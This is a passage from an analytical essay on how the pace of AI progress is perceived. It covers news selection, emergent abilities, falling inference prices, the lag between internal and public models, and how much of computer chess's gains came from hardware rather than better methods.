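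The choice of comparison can also make a step look larger than it is. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos, a model with dramatic hacking abilities, two months after that. Todd wrote that this felt like an acceleration, but that it was too early to tell. Opus 4.6 scored 5 points more than Opus 4.5 on the Epoch index, an unusually large step. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached the same level two months earlier, in December 2025, so the leap that Anthropic's customers saw barely changed the best score in the industry.

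### Companies and newspapers choose the events

Companies decide which contests to hold and when, and they have little reason to hold them in public while they expect to lose. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a private match. DeepMind didn't announce the result until three months later, when it also announced the coming match against Lee Sedol.

Television viewers who saw IBM's Watson play *Jeopardy!* in February 2011 did not see the years of gradual improvement behind it. *Building Watson* (2010), by Ferrucci and colleagues, who led the project, plots the system's accuracy version by version from 2007. It compares the system with past *Jeopardy!* winners, who typically answered 40–50% of the questions and got 85–95% of those right. The first system the team tried performed far worse. Successive versions improved towards the winners' range over about three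 years, and by 2010 Watson was playing practice games against former contestants.

Some companies do lose in public first. IBM lost to Kasparov in 1996, and OpenAI's system for the video game *Dota 2* lost to professionals at the game's world championship in August 2018, eight months before it beat the reigning champions. Anyone looking for a trend can find these earlier attempts, but people remember the wins.

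News organisations select events in a similar way. In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge argued that an event is more likely to become news if it unfolds on the timescale of the news itself. Their example was a dam, whose inauguration gets reported while its construction does not. They also expected clear events to become news more often than ambiguous ones. Both tendencies favour a match with a winner over an index that rises by about a point a month.

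A gradual trend can become news when someone publishes a report on it. METR published its findings about Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) appeared the same day. The article reported that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. By then, the change had been going on for about a year.

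### How people judge gradual change

People might see a jump even when they can see all the data. The closest experiments concern the climate, so they are evidence about AI only by analogy. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed some people a graph of a town's winter temperatures over the decades, and showed others whether the local lake had frozen each winter. Both sets of data reflected the same warming.

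Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake data judged the impact of climate change to be greater. The effect was consistent but modest, at 0.4 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the lake data would give the higher rating about 61% of the time. Follow-up experiments with 398 more people suggested that the yes-or-no data had this effect because it created an illusion of a sudden shift from years when the lake froze to years when it didn't.

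A chess match is similar, but Liu and Dubey's participants saw a long series of yes-or-no results at once, whereas the public usually hears about a single match. The participants were also judging a harm, and people may judge improvements differently. In *The Tipping Point of Perceived Change* (2017), Ed O'Brien and Nadav Klein found that people needed less evidence to conclude that something had got worse than that it had improved. If this carries over to AI, people would be slow to recognize gradual gains and would have to revise their view all at once after a striking win.

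Compounding growth, such as that of METR's time horizon, is even harder to judge. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people a series that began 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 and asked them to estimate its value five steps later. The answer is over 20,000, and most people guessed less than a tenth of that. Someone who underestimates AI's growth in the same way will find each new system surprising, even if the growth rate stays constant.

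### Do abilities emerge suddenly?

AI researchers have also disagreed about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Small versions of GPT-3, for example, could hardly do three-digit addition, but performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models' performance. If so, developers might not know what a larger model could do, including anything dangerous, until they had trained it.

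Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten digits, and a test counts it as correct only if all ten are right. Assuming the digits are independent, a model that gets each digit right 70% of the time scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. Steady improvement on each digit therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply.

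Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right, the sharp rise became a smooth one. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that over 92% of the apparently emergent abilities occurred under two metrics. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only when the model ranked the right option first. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-processing models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

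Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that an exact-match score can hide gradual gains, but they doubted that this explained every case. People also often need an exact answer, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues' result therefore bears more on whether researchers can predict an ability than on how suddenly it becomes useful.

Gaps between model sizes, like gaps between releases, can make steady progress look sudden. The largest GPT-3 model had 175 billion parameters and the next largest had 13 billion. OpenAI trained no model between those sizes, so a gradual change between them would look like a jump on a chart.

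Later findings support neither side completely:

- Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted performance against how well models predict text, instead of against their size. On some tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction reached a certain quality, and then rose. This happened even with metrics that give partial credit, which Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover.
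- Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, trained small models further on a specific task and found that the ability then appeared in weaker models than before. They used the shift to predict when it would appear without the extra training, in some cases for models with up to four times the compute.
- Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same small models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks the runs split into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't. The share of successful runs changed gradually with size, but anyone who trained a single model of each size could see an abrupt jump.

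The metric explains most of the original cases, but probably not all. Even the remaining cases are easier to predict than Wei and colleagues feared, because researchers can often find a quantity that changes smoothly before the ability appears.

### Where the jump is real

Reasoning models are the clearest case of a real jump in the recent record. Epoch AI found that they brought both a one-off rise in performance and a faster trend. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. On that date, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and its line for non-reasoning models is at about 132.6. The gap of almost 5 points equals about nine months of progress at the old pace.

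The jump also appears in the individual records. o1-mini scored 6.6 points above the previous best model, which was less than three months old, and the full o1 added another 6 points in December. No later record up to the summer of 2026 added more than 3.2 points. A long gap between releases can't explain the rise. Neither can a yes-or-no threshold, because the index combines many benchmarks. The change in the tests might explain part of it, and the new way of training and running these models is also a plausible cause.

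The public response didn't match the size of this jump. The full o1, one of the largest steps on the index, came out in December 2024 amid the newspaper stories about a slowdown. GPT-5 became known as a disappointment even though it was almost exactly on trend.

Two more recent candidates are harder to judge. The first is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The company compared the slope of its own capability index before and after various earlier models. The summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.28 times the earlier one, depending on which model marked the split. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, which made its score less certain.

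The second is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Globaia gives its score on the Epoch index as 174. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to records up to June, puts a new record in November at about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the top of that interval, and a small recalculation of the index could move it inside or outside. AlphaGo may have been a real jump too, depending on how strong earlier Go programs were.

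## What progress goes unseen between the headlines?

Outsiders can test a model such as Claude Fable 5.2 once a company releases it, but other progress is harder to see. Companies may build AI into products that nobody calls AI, or an old ability may become ten times cheaper without improving. Models also gain skills that few people use, and a company's employees can work with a model long before the public can.

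### AI under other names

Newspaper coverage of AI fell to its low point in 1995, but several AI systems went into large-scale use around that time.

During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, American forces used a program called DART to plan transport for up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, DART produced in hours plans that would have taken weeks with older methods. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said that DART alone had more than repaid the agency's thirty years of spending on AI. That claim deserves some doubt because DARPA had a budget to defend.

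In 1992 AT&T began using speech recognition in place of operators for collect calls and other calls with special billing. The system understood only a few phrases, but it handled about 1.2 billion transactions a year, according to Biing-Hwang Juang and Lawrence Rabiner's history *Automatic Speech Recognition* (2005).

Banks started using a neural network to read cheques in 1996. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), Yann LeCun and colleagues explain that such a system paid for itself once it could read half of the cheques correctly and misread no more than 1%, leaving the rest to people. Theirs was among the first to reach that threshold, which was like the ones that produce milestones but mattered only to banks. The system was soon reading several million cheques a day.

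Someone who deposited a cheque or made a collect call had no reason to think about AI. Fast and Horvitz's count would also miss articles about these systems that didn't mention AI or robots. Some researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" at the time because it put funders off, so the low point in coverage may partly reflect a change of vocabulary.

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described in *Machines Who Think* how other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with only the problems they haven't solved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that people dismiss each piece of AI as mere computation once they understand it.

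It isn't always a mistake to stop calling something AI, since chess turned out to need less general intelligence than people had assumed. But judging the field's progress by what is still called AI leaves out most of what worked.

The evidence for the AI effect is mostly anecdotal, and the best-known experiment tests something slightly different. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes this experiment, by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin. They listed 20 human attributes, ten that AI shared, such as using logic and recognising faces, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour or feeling love. About 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or the attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human.

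People who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential. Santoro and Monin had also predicted that these readers would rate the shared attributes as less essential, which is closer to what McCorduck described, but this didn't happen. People who learned that machines use logic still considered logic just as central to human nature. The experiment asked about being human, and a person can think that love matters more than logic while still regarding logic as a sign of intelligence.

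*Moving the Goal Posts* reports a similar shift in how people judge art. Compared with participants who saw only human work, those who rated an AI-made sculpture before a human-made one gave more weight to criteria that apply less well to AI. Both studies suggest that people change their standards in response to AI, but neither shows that they stop using the word "intelligence" for a task once a machine has mastered it.

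Companies now advertise AI in almost anything, so less AI progress probably goes by other names than before. The larger gaps in public knowledge are likely elsewhere.

### The same ability for less money

Making a program faster can matter as much as giving it a new ability, but no contest marks the improvement. An old example is mixed integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, as when an airline assigns aircraft to flights and can't send half a plane. Grace found that programs for solving these problems roughly doubled in speed every year.

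Robert Bixby, who helped found two of the companies that sell software for linear and mixed-integer programming, measured how much faster better methods had made it. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012), he compared successive versions of one program on the same machine. Between 1991 and 2007 the program became more than 29,000 times faster, a speedup of about 1.9 times a year, but hardly anyone outside the industry heard about it. A job that once took a whole day would take three seconds, even without a faster computer.

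The price of a language model's work has fallen faster still. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens a model used, meaning the words and word fragments it read and wrote, by the price per token. They then fitted a formula of this form:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

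The coefficient β₂ measures how much the price of a given level of performance changes in a year. With natural logarithms, a β₂ of −1.6 means the price falls fivefold each year, and −2.3 means tenfold.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of answering mathematics and PhD-level science questions fell five- to tenfold per year. At that rate, work that cost $100 at the start of the period cost about $3 to $8 nineteen months later. This estimate covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, which are the ones a careful buyer would choose. Across all models, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two.

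Other estimates differ enormously. Epoch AI found that the price of matching a given model fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task and the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Epoch AI tracked the price per token, but reasoning models use far more tokens than their predecessors. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses ten times as many tokens, the bill rises fivefold. The cost of the whole task is therefore a better guide to what users pay.

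*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or almost threefold a year. The price halved every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. These declines look slow beside the others, probably because Du tracks the price of a class of models. A cheap model in 2026 can do much more than a cheap model in 2020, and the price alone doesn't reflect that.

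Most people never see these prices because they use a free chatbot or pay a fixed monthly fee. When answers become cheaper to produce, these users get higher usage limits or free access to features that used to cost money. DeepSeek's $5.6 million training run was an exception, but the shock came a month after the company published the figure.

Meanwhile, the best models have become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on a set of reasoning puzzles. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the science benchmark constant, scores improved about half as fast.

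Headline scores can therefore both overstate and understate progress. They overstate how much more a fixed budget buys at the frontier, and they don't show how cheap last year's abilities have become. In a debate about the cost of reasoning models, Epoch AI makes the related point that the high price of a new ability may not last, because the cost of reaching any given level falls so quickly. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' data, in which the price of the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest.

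### Skills that few people test

Everyday questions are often too easy to show how much a model has improved. The formula that Ho and colleagues used for benchmarks can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose the slope is 2 and a model's capability rises from 2 to 3 on their scale. On everyday questions with a difficulty of 0, the share of good answers rises from 98.2% to 99.8%. On expert problems with a difficulty of 3.5, it rises from 5% to 27%. An improvement that transforms a mathematician's work can therefore go unnoticed by someone who wants a recipe.

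Real users could in principle notice that errors had fallen from about one answer in 56 to one in 400 in this example, but they would have to check hundreds of answers to be sure. They also judge a chatbot by its manner, as the complaints about GPT-5 showed.

Lovely described an early case of this gap. In June 2023, the best model barely did better than chance on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions. By September 2024, o1 had outscored human experts in the relevant fields. During the same period, chatbots still miscounted the letters in "strawberry", a mistake that anyone could see and tell a friend about.

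AI got much further in research mathematics in 2026. On 20 February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an unreleased model's attempts at ten research-level problems set by experts who already knew the answers. On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on open problems, some decades old. An internal version of GPT-6 Astra found these results using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total.

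On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. It had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI supplied complete proofs in Lean for 42% of the results. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, and 14 others needed repairs.

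The problems were different in each release, so we can't use these releases to measure a rate of progress. But in under eight months OpenAI went from ten problems with known answers to hundreds with no known answers. Leech and colleagues note that five years earlier all AI systems struggled with simple word problems from primary school.

The average October result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive consumer plan. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this compute cost $100 to $1,000. By contrast, OpenAI had set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier.

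A reader of headlines could miss the progress that OpenAI's model made on the Riemann hypothesis in October. The hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a strip where a quantity called the real part is between 0 and 1, and under the hypothesis they are all on the centre line, at ½. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from thin, narrowing regions at the strip's edges. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which excludes them from a quarter of the strip.

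As a result, the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, this limit is about 10²¹, compared with about 10¹² if every zero is on the centre line. The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also getting the full hypothesis.

Alpöge released the full proof in November. It came from a company other than OpenAI and may not have depended on OpenAI's result. Still, anyone who heard only about the November proof would have thought the question went from untouched to settled in a day, even though a large part of the strip had been cleared the month before.

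Other specialist skills are just as hard for the public to judge. Few people maintain large software projects, and even fewer have a network on which they can legally test a model's hacking ability. Most people have to rely on test results or on how cautiously companies behave. In late November 2026 Anthropic postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, including those against unauthorised hacking. The delay suggests that the company takes the model's hacking ability seriously, but the public can't tell from it how much that ability improved.

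### Models that only employees can use

OpenAI had not released the model behind the October manuscripts when it posted them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls it an "internal frontier model", the same one that had settled the Navier–Stokes problem four weeks earlier, and says the company was working to release it responsibly. OpenAI also had some of the results weeks before it posted them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) links to a withdrawn manuscript whose file name includes the date 18 September, 18 days before it was published.

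OpenAI employees had GPT-6 Astra at least five weeks before everyone else did. OpenAI announced the ten mathematical results on 1 August, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported the model's release in the second week of September. Employees must have had the model for some time before August, since they had already used it to find the results and prepare the papers.

A chart in METR's assessment of Anthropic allows a better estimate, because it shows both the company's public models and its internal ones, with each internal model dated by when most employees could use it. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compared the two day by day from late February to late September 2026. On average, the best internal model was about 5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, or 5.4 after allowing for a period when the company had rolled back its public model Fable.

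At the recent pace METR measured, about 29 points a year, a 5-point gap equals about nine weeks of progress. At the company's earlier pace, it would have equaled about four months. The figure covers one company over seven months and could easily differ at OpenAI or Google.

Companies have a strong incentive to publicise progress because it attracts customers and investors, so there is reason to think little of it stays hidden for long. The mathematics results partly support this. OpenAI announced work by unreleased models in February, August, September and October, and in October it also disclosed how many problems the model had attempted. People who followed the subject knew about the models' abilities well before they could use them.

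But a company can advertise a result and withhold the method. Only ten of the October results came with OpenAI's prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Anthropic said it made redactions in METR's assessment to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Companies have an incentive to keep their methods secret even when they publicize results, because the most important advances are also the most useful to rivals.

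The incentive to release a model may weaken as well. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the gap between internal and public models will grow by default. If progress speeds up, the same delay in weeks means a bigger difference in ability. A public release also takes work that a company can skip if only its own staff use the model: filters against misuse, an interface, agreements with cloud providers, and training for tasks such as slide design. That work slows down the next model. A company that expects to earn far more from being first to superintelligence than from selling today's model might decide that a release isn't worth the delay.

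Some recent events fit Patel's argument. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as ready to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the safety work by January. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that some staff consider unreleased models too powerful ever to release.

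GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and came out about seven months later, in March 2023, a much longer delay than the estimate for Anthropic in 2026. Companies have since released models sooner after training, presumably because competition increased. Patel's prediction requires that trend to reverse, and one postponed model is weak evidence that it has.

Unreleased models can affect progress because employees use them to build their successors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but its estimates of the current pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

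Outside judgements of this work reach the public late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered the models Anthropic had 16 weeks earlier, on 15 July. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

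All of these delays come from models that a company eventually released or described. They exclude any model its developer never mentioned, so they can't be used to estimate how much progress is never made public.

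## How much of computers' rise at chess came from faster machines?

Chess is the best-documented case for separating the effect of faster machines from that of better methods. The record goes back to the 1950s, most of the important programs have ratings, and people can still run some of the old ones on new computers. The record also includes Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, so we can check whether playing strength jumped at that milestone.

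### How a chess program chooses a move

To choose a move, a chess program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those. Chess programmers call each move by one player a ply. At a certain depth, the program stops and scores each position it has reached, for example by counting the pieces and subtracting something for an exposed king. It then works backwards, assuming that each player will choose their best move, and plays the move that leads to the highest score.

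Looking further ahead can make up for a crude evaluation. A program that only counts pieces will take a pawn even if doing so loses its queen two moves later, unless its search reaches the queen's capture.

Each extra ply (one move by one player) that a chess program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it has to evaluate. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give the example of a game in which each player has ten possible moves every turn. Looking four plies ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so the same searches in chess would cover about 1.5 million and 1.8 billion positions.

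Programs avoid most of this work with a method called alpha–beta pruning. Suppose a program has already found a move that keeps the game level. If it tries a second move and finds one reply that wins the program's queen, it can reject that move without examining the other replies. At best, this cuts the effective number of choices per ply from 35 to about six, the square root of 35. In *Deep Blue System Overview*, Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) likewise estimated that each extra ply requires, on average, a sixfold increase in speed. At that rate, searching three plies deeper requires a machine 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times as fast.

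### IBM built Deep Blue for speed

Deep Blue's history began in 1985 at Carnegie Mellon University. A chess program there was already running on one of the fastest workstations available, but the doctoral student Feng-hsiung Hsu moved its most time-critical part, listing the possible moves, onto a custom chip. The new machine, ChipTest, examined 50,000 positions a second, according to BYTE magazine's *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* (1997). Its successor, Deep Thought, examined about 700,000. In 1988 it became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a tournament game, the same year Kasparov said that no computer would do so before 2000.

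Hsu and Murray Campbell joined IBM in 1989, and that October Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought in an exhibition match. Hsu and colleagues calculated what it would take to draw level with him. Kasparov's rating was about 350 points higher than the machine's, and they added another 200 because he had studied its earlier games. They expected each extra ply to add about 200 points, so closing the 550-point gap would take roughly three more plies. That meant searching 216 times as many positions, which raised the target from Deep Thought's 700,000 positions a second to at least 150 million.

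The figure of 200 points per ply came from experiments. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, played his chess machine Belle against copies of itself that searched to different depths. Each extra ply added about 200 points, although the gains shrank beyond eight plies. Chess 4.5, a leading program of the 1970s, gained more than 200 points when it ran on a supercomputer ten times as fast as its usual machine. These tests are better evidence of the effect of speed than a history of ratings, because the program stayed the same while the speed or depth changed.

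C. J. Tan, who managed the Deep Blue project, stated the rule slightly differently, as 200 points for every tenfold increase in speed. By his version, gaining 550 points would require about 390 million positions a second instead of 150 million. IBM could use the rule to estimate that it needed a machine hundreds of times faster, but not to predict exactly when it would win.

Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second, mostly because of its 480 custom chips. Each chip listed moves, evaluated positions and controlled its own part of the search. The evaluation circuits took up two thirds of the chip's area and assessed features such as king safety, trapped pieces and pawns with a clear path to promotion. Ordinary processors searched the first several plies and passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the last four or five.

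IBM's figure of 11.38 billion floating-point operations per second for Deep Blue covers only its general-purpose processors, not its chess chips. Hsu and colleagues estimated that a general-purpose computer would need 2,000 to 3,000 instructions to search one position as their chip did. At 200 million positions a second, matching Deep Blue would therefore take 400–600 billion instructions a second.

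Most of this speed came from using more chips rather than better ones. Deep Thought's processors each examined about 500,000 positions a second, and *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives 2 to 2.5 million for Deep Blue's. Each processor was therefore four or five times as fast, while the whole machine was almost 290 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for about a quarter of the increase. The rest came from using hundreds of them, which IBM could afford and most AI researchers could not, a contrast the roboticist Hans Moravec has stressed.

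The Deep Blue that won in May 1997 was about twice as fast as the one that lost in February 1996, which would be worth 60 to 80 points by the team's rules. The team also redesigned the evaluation, raising the number of chess features it recognised from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Hsu called the speed of the new chips "secondary", though still important.

The match's six games are too few to show which change mattered more. Kasparov also resigned the second game in a position that analysts later found he could have drawn, and a draw would have made the final score 3–3.

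### Ratings rose steadily before and after 1997

Computer chess ratings show no break at the time of the match. Grace measured a smooth gain of about 50 points a year from the 1960s until about 2008. Thompson and colleagues used a different set of programs and found a somewhat smaller average gain of 38 points a year for 1957–2019.

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard computers. The group measured each jump by the number of years normal progress would have taken to produce it. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* reports no jump worth ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The most notable one, in 2008, was worth four years.

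Even the 2008 jump came partly from better hardware. Grace notes that the association switched that year to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. A new version of the program Rybka took the lead at the same time. Two other rating lists also showed a large rise without changing their hardware, so some of the improvement came from the new version.

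The Swedish list shows that the programs people could buy didn't suddenly improve in 1997. Deep Blue was never on the list, so we can't use it to measure IBM's lead over those programs, which was probably several years. In 1999 Hsu thought that a faster chip, examining 30 million positions a second, might allow a desktop computer to beat the world champion. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 on an ordinary PC that examined about 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. This suggests that programs had become much better at choosing and evaluating positions.

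Chess programs kept improving after most of the public had stopped following them. According to *Retrospect Match* (Vinvin, 2019), Rebel 6 was second on the Swedish rating list in 1994–95, with a rating of 2,415 on a PC of that period. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) rates a new version of Rebel at 3,544 but ranks it only tenth.

### Does compute explain 88% of the progress?

Thompson and colleagues compared the ratings of 31 programs with their compute, which they measured in positions examined per second. The line that best fits the data is

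rating = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(compute)

so each tenfold increase in compute goes with 242 more points. Differences in compute accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. They found a similar slope of 246 points in Go. In weather forecasting, a tenfold increase went with three-day temperature forecasts that were a third of a degree Fahrenheit more accurate.

The 88% measures how well a program's rating can be predicted from its speed, not the share of progress due to faster machines. Because machines and methods both improved over time, speed would be a good predictor even if much of the progress came from better methods.

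The growth rates in the same study show the problem. Compute grew by 38% a year, a factor of 10^0.14, while ratings rose by 37.6 points a year. Dividing 37.6 by 0.14 gives 269 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is close to 242. Suppose that half of the yearly gain had come from better methods that would have worked on any machine. Ten times the compute would then add only about 134 points. But if the methods had improved at a steady rate alongside the machines, the calculation would still give about 269 points, and compute would appear to explain nearly 100% of the variation.

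Thompson and colleagues give two reasons for believing that compute caused the gains. Engineers in these fields have tested what happens when the same system gets more compute, and the owners of the systems paid large sums for faster machines. In chess, the cost of these machines peaked around the Kasparov matches and then fell. These are good reasons to believe that compute helps, and the tests on Belle and Chess 4.5 support this, but none of this evidence shows that compute caused 88% of the progress.

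The study also defines the contribution of compute broadly, to include the changes in method that programmers needed to use more compute, such as ways of dividing a search among many processors. Counting positions per second brings in some ordinary programming skill too, since faster code examines more positions on the same computer. The 88% is therefore closer to the combined contribution of the machines and the methods that came with them than to the contribution of hardware alone.

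Grace attributed only about half of the progress to hardware, using comparisons that came closer to holding hardware constant. On one rating list, the best program of 2013 was 256 points ahead of the best program of 2006 when both used the same number of processors. That is a gain of about 37 points a year without faster hardware, although most of it came in a single jump and the rate may not be typical.

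Grace also reports a rule of thumb among chess programmers that doubling a processor's speed adds 60 points. If speed doubles every two years, hardware contributes 30 of the 50 points gained each year, or 60%. With 40 points per doubling, the share drops to 40%. Grace calls such estimates "very noisy", and "about half" is no more precise than the range from 40% to 60%.

### A modern program on a 1994 computer

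Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with a modern program, Stockfish 8, which was one of the strongest of 2016. Hippke ran 10,000 games between Stockfish, slowed-down copies of it and a series of older programs, and calculated how Stockfish's rating fell as it searched fewer positions. Hippke then used old benchmark results to match these search speeds to real processors.

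Stockfish's rating fell to about 2,850, Kasparov's level, when it was limited to 68 million instructions a second. The 486-DX4, a PC processor introduced in 1994, could perform about 70 million. An ordinary desktop computer running a program from 2016 could therefore have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue beat him.

Hippke concluded that better methods were equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. The reduction in compute is even greater compared with Deep Blue. If a general-purpose computer would have needed 400–600 billion instructions a second to do Deep Blue's work, Stockfish reached a similar level with several thousand times less computing power.

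The exact year is uncertain because Stockfish had more memory in the test than a typical PC had in 1994, and because ratings of computers and people can only be compared approximately. Hippke estimated that the compute figures could be wrong by 20 to 50%, which is small compared with a difference of a factor of hundreds.

Even given this result, hardware was important to Deep Blue's win in 1997. Stockfish didn't exist yet, and faster hardware was the quickest known way to gain 550 rating points.

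### Swapping the programs and the machines

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a two-part test and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who ran it well. The first part measures how little compute a new program needs to match the old program on its old machine. The second measures how much compute the old program needs to match the new program on its new machine.

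The two answers can differ because programmers write for the machines they have. Christiano distinguishes between gains from better software, from bigger computers, and from software better adapted to bigger computers. The first half of the test mainly measures the gains from better software. The second half also includes the gains from adaptation, because the old program's developers had no reason to prepare it for a machine hundreds of times faster.

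Deep Blue's designers had seen something similar with their earlier machine, Deep Thought. Belle's games against itself suggested that extra speed would improve play less and less, but Deep Thought later played well above the level those games predicted for its speed. Hsu and colleagues suspected that this was because Deep Thought, unlike Belle, was designed for deep searches.

In one of Hippke's experiments, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021), Stockfish 3 from 2013 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13 from 2021. A good PC processor became about eight times as fast over the same period. Measured on a logarithmic scale, as for Deep Blue's chips, faster hardware contributed 38% of the combined gain of 256 times (32 × 8).

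Counting rating points instead puts hardware's share at 30 to 50%, depending on the opponents used to calculate the ratings. The eightfold speed-up was worth 189 points to Stockfish 3. The total gap between the versions was 379 points on a list that included many other programs, but 631 when Stockfish played only against itself, because matches between versions of the same program exaggerate the difference between them.

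A test over a longer period was harder, because the old program almost never scored. Stockfish 13 won all of the first 1,000 games against Rebel 6, so Hippke couldn't calculate how much weaker Rebel was. Later, on rented computers, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none. That implies a gap of about 940 points and a rating of 2,689 for Rebel on the modern machine. Rebel had gained 274 points from almost 200 times as much compute, or about 120 points for each tenfold increase. This is half the slope that Thompson and colleagues found by comparing different programs.

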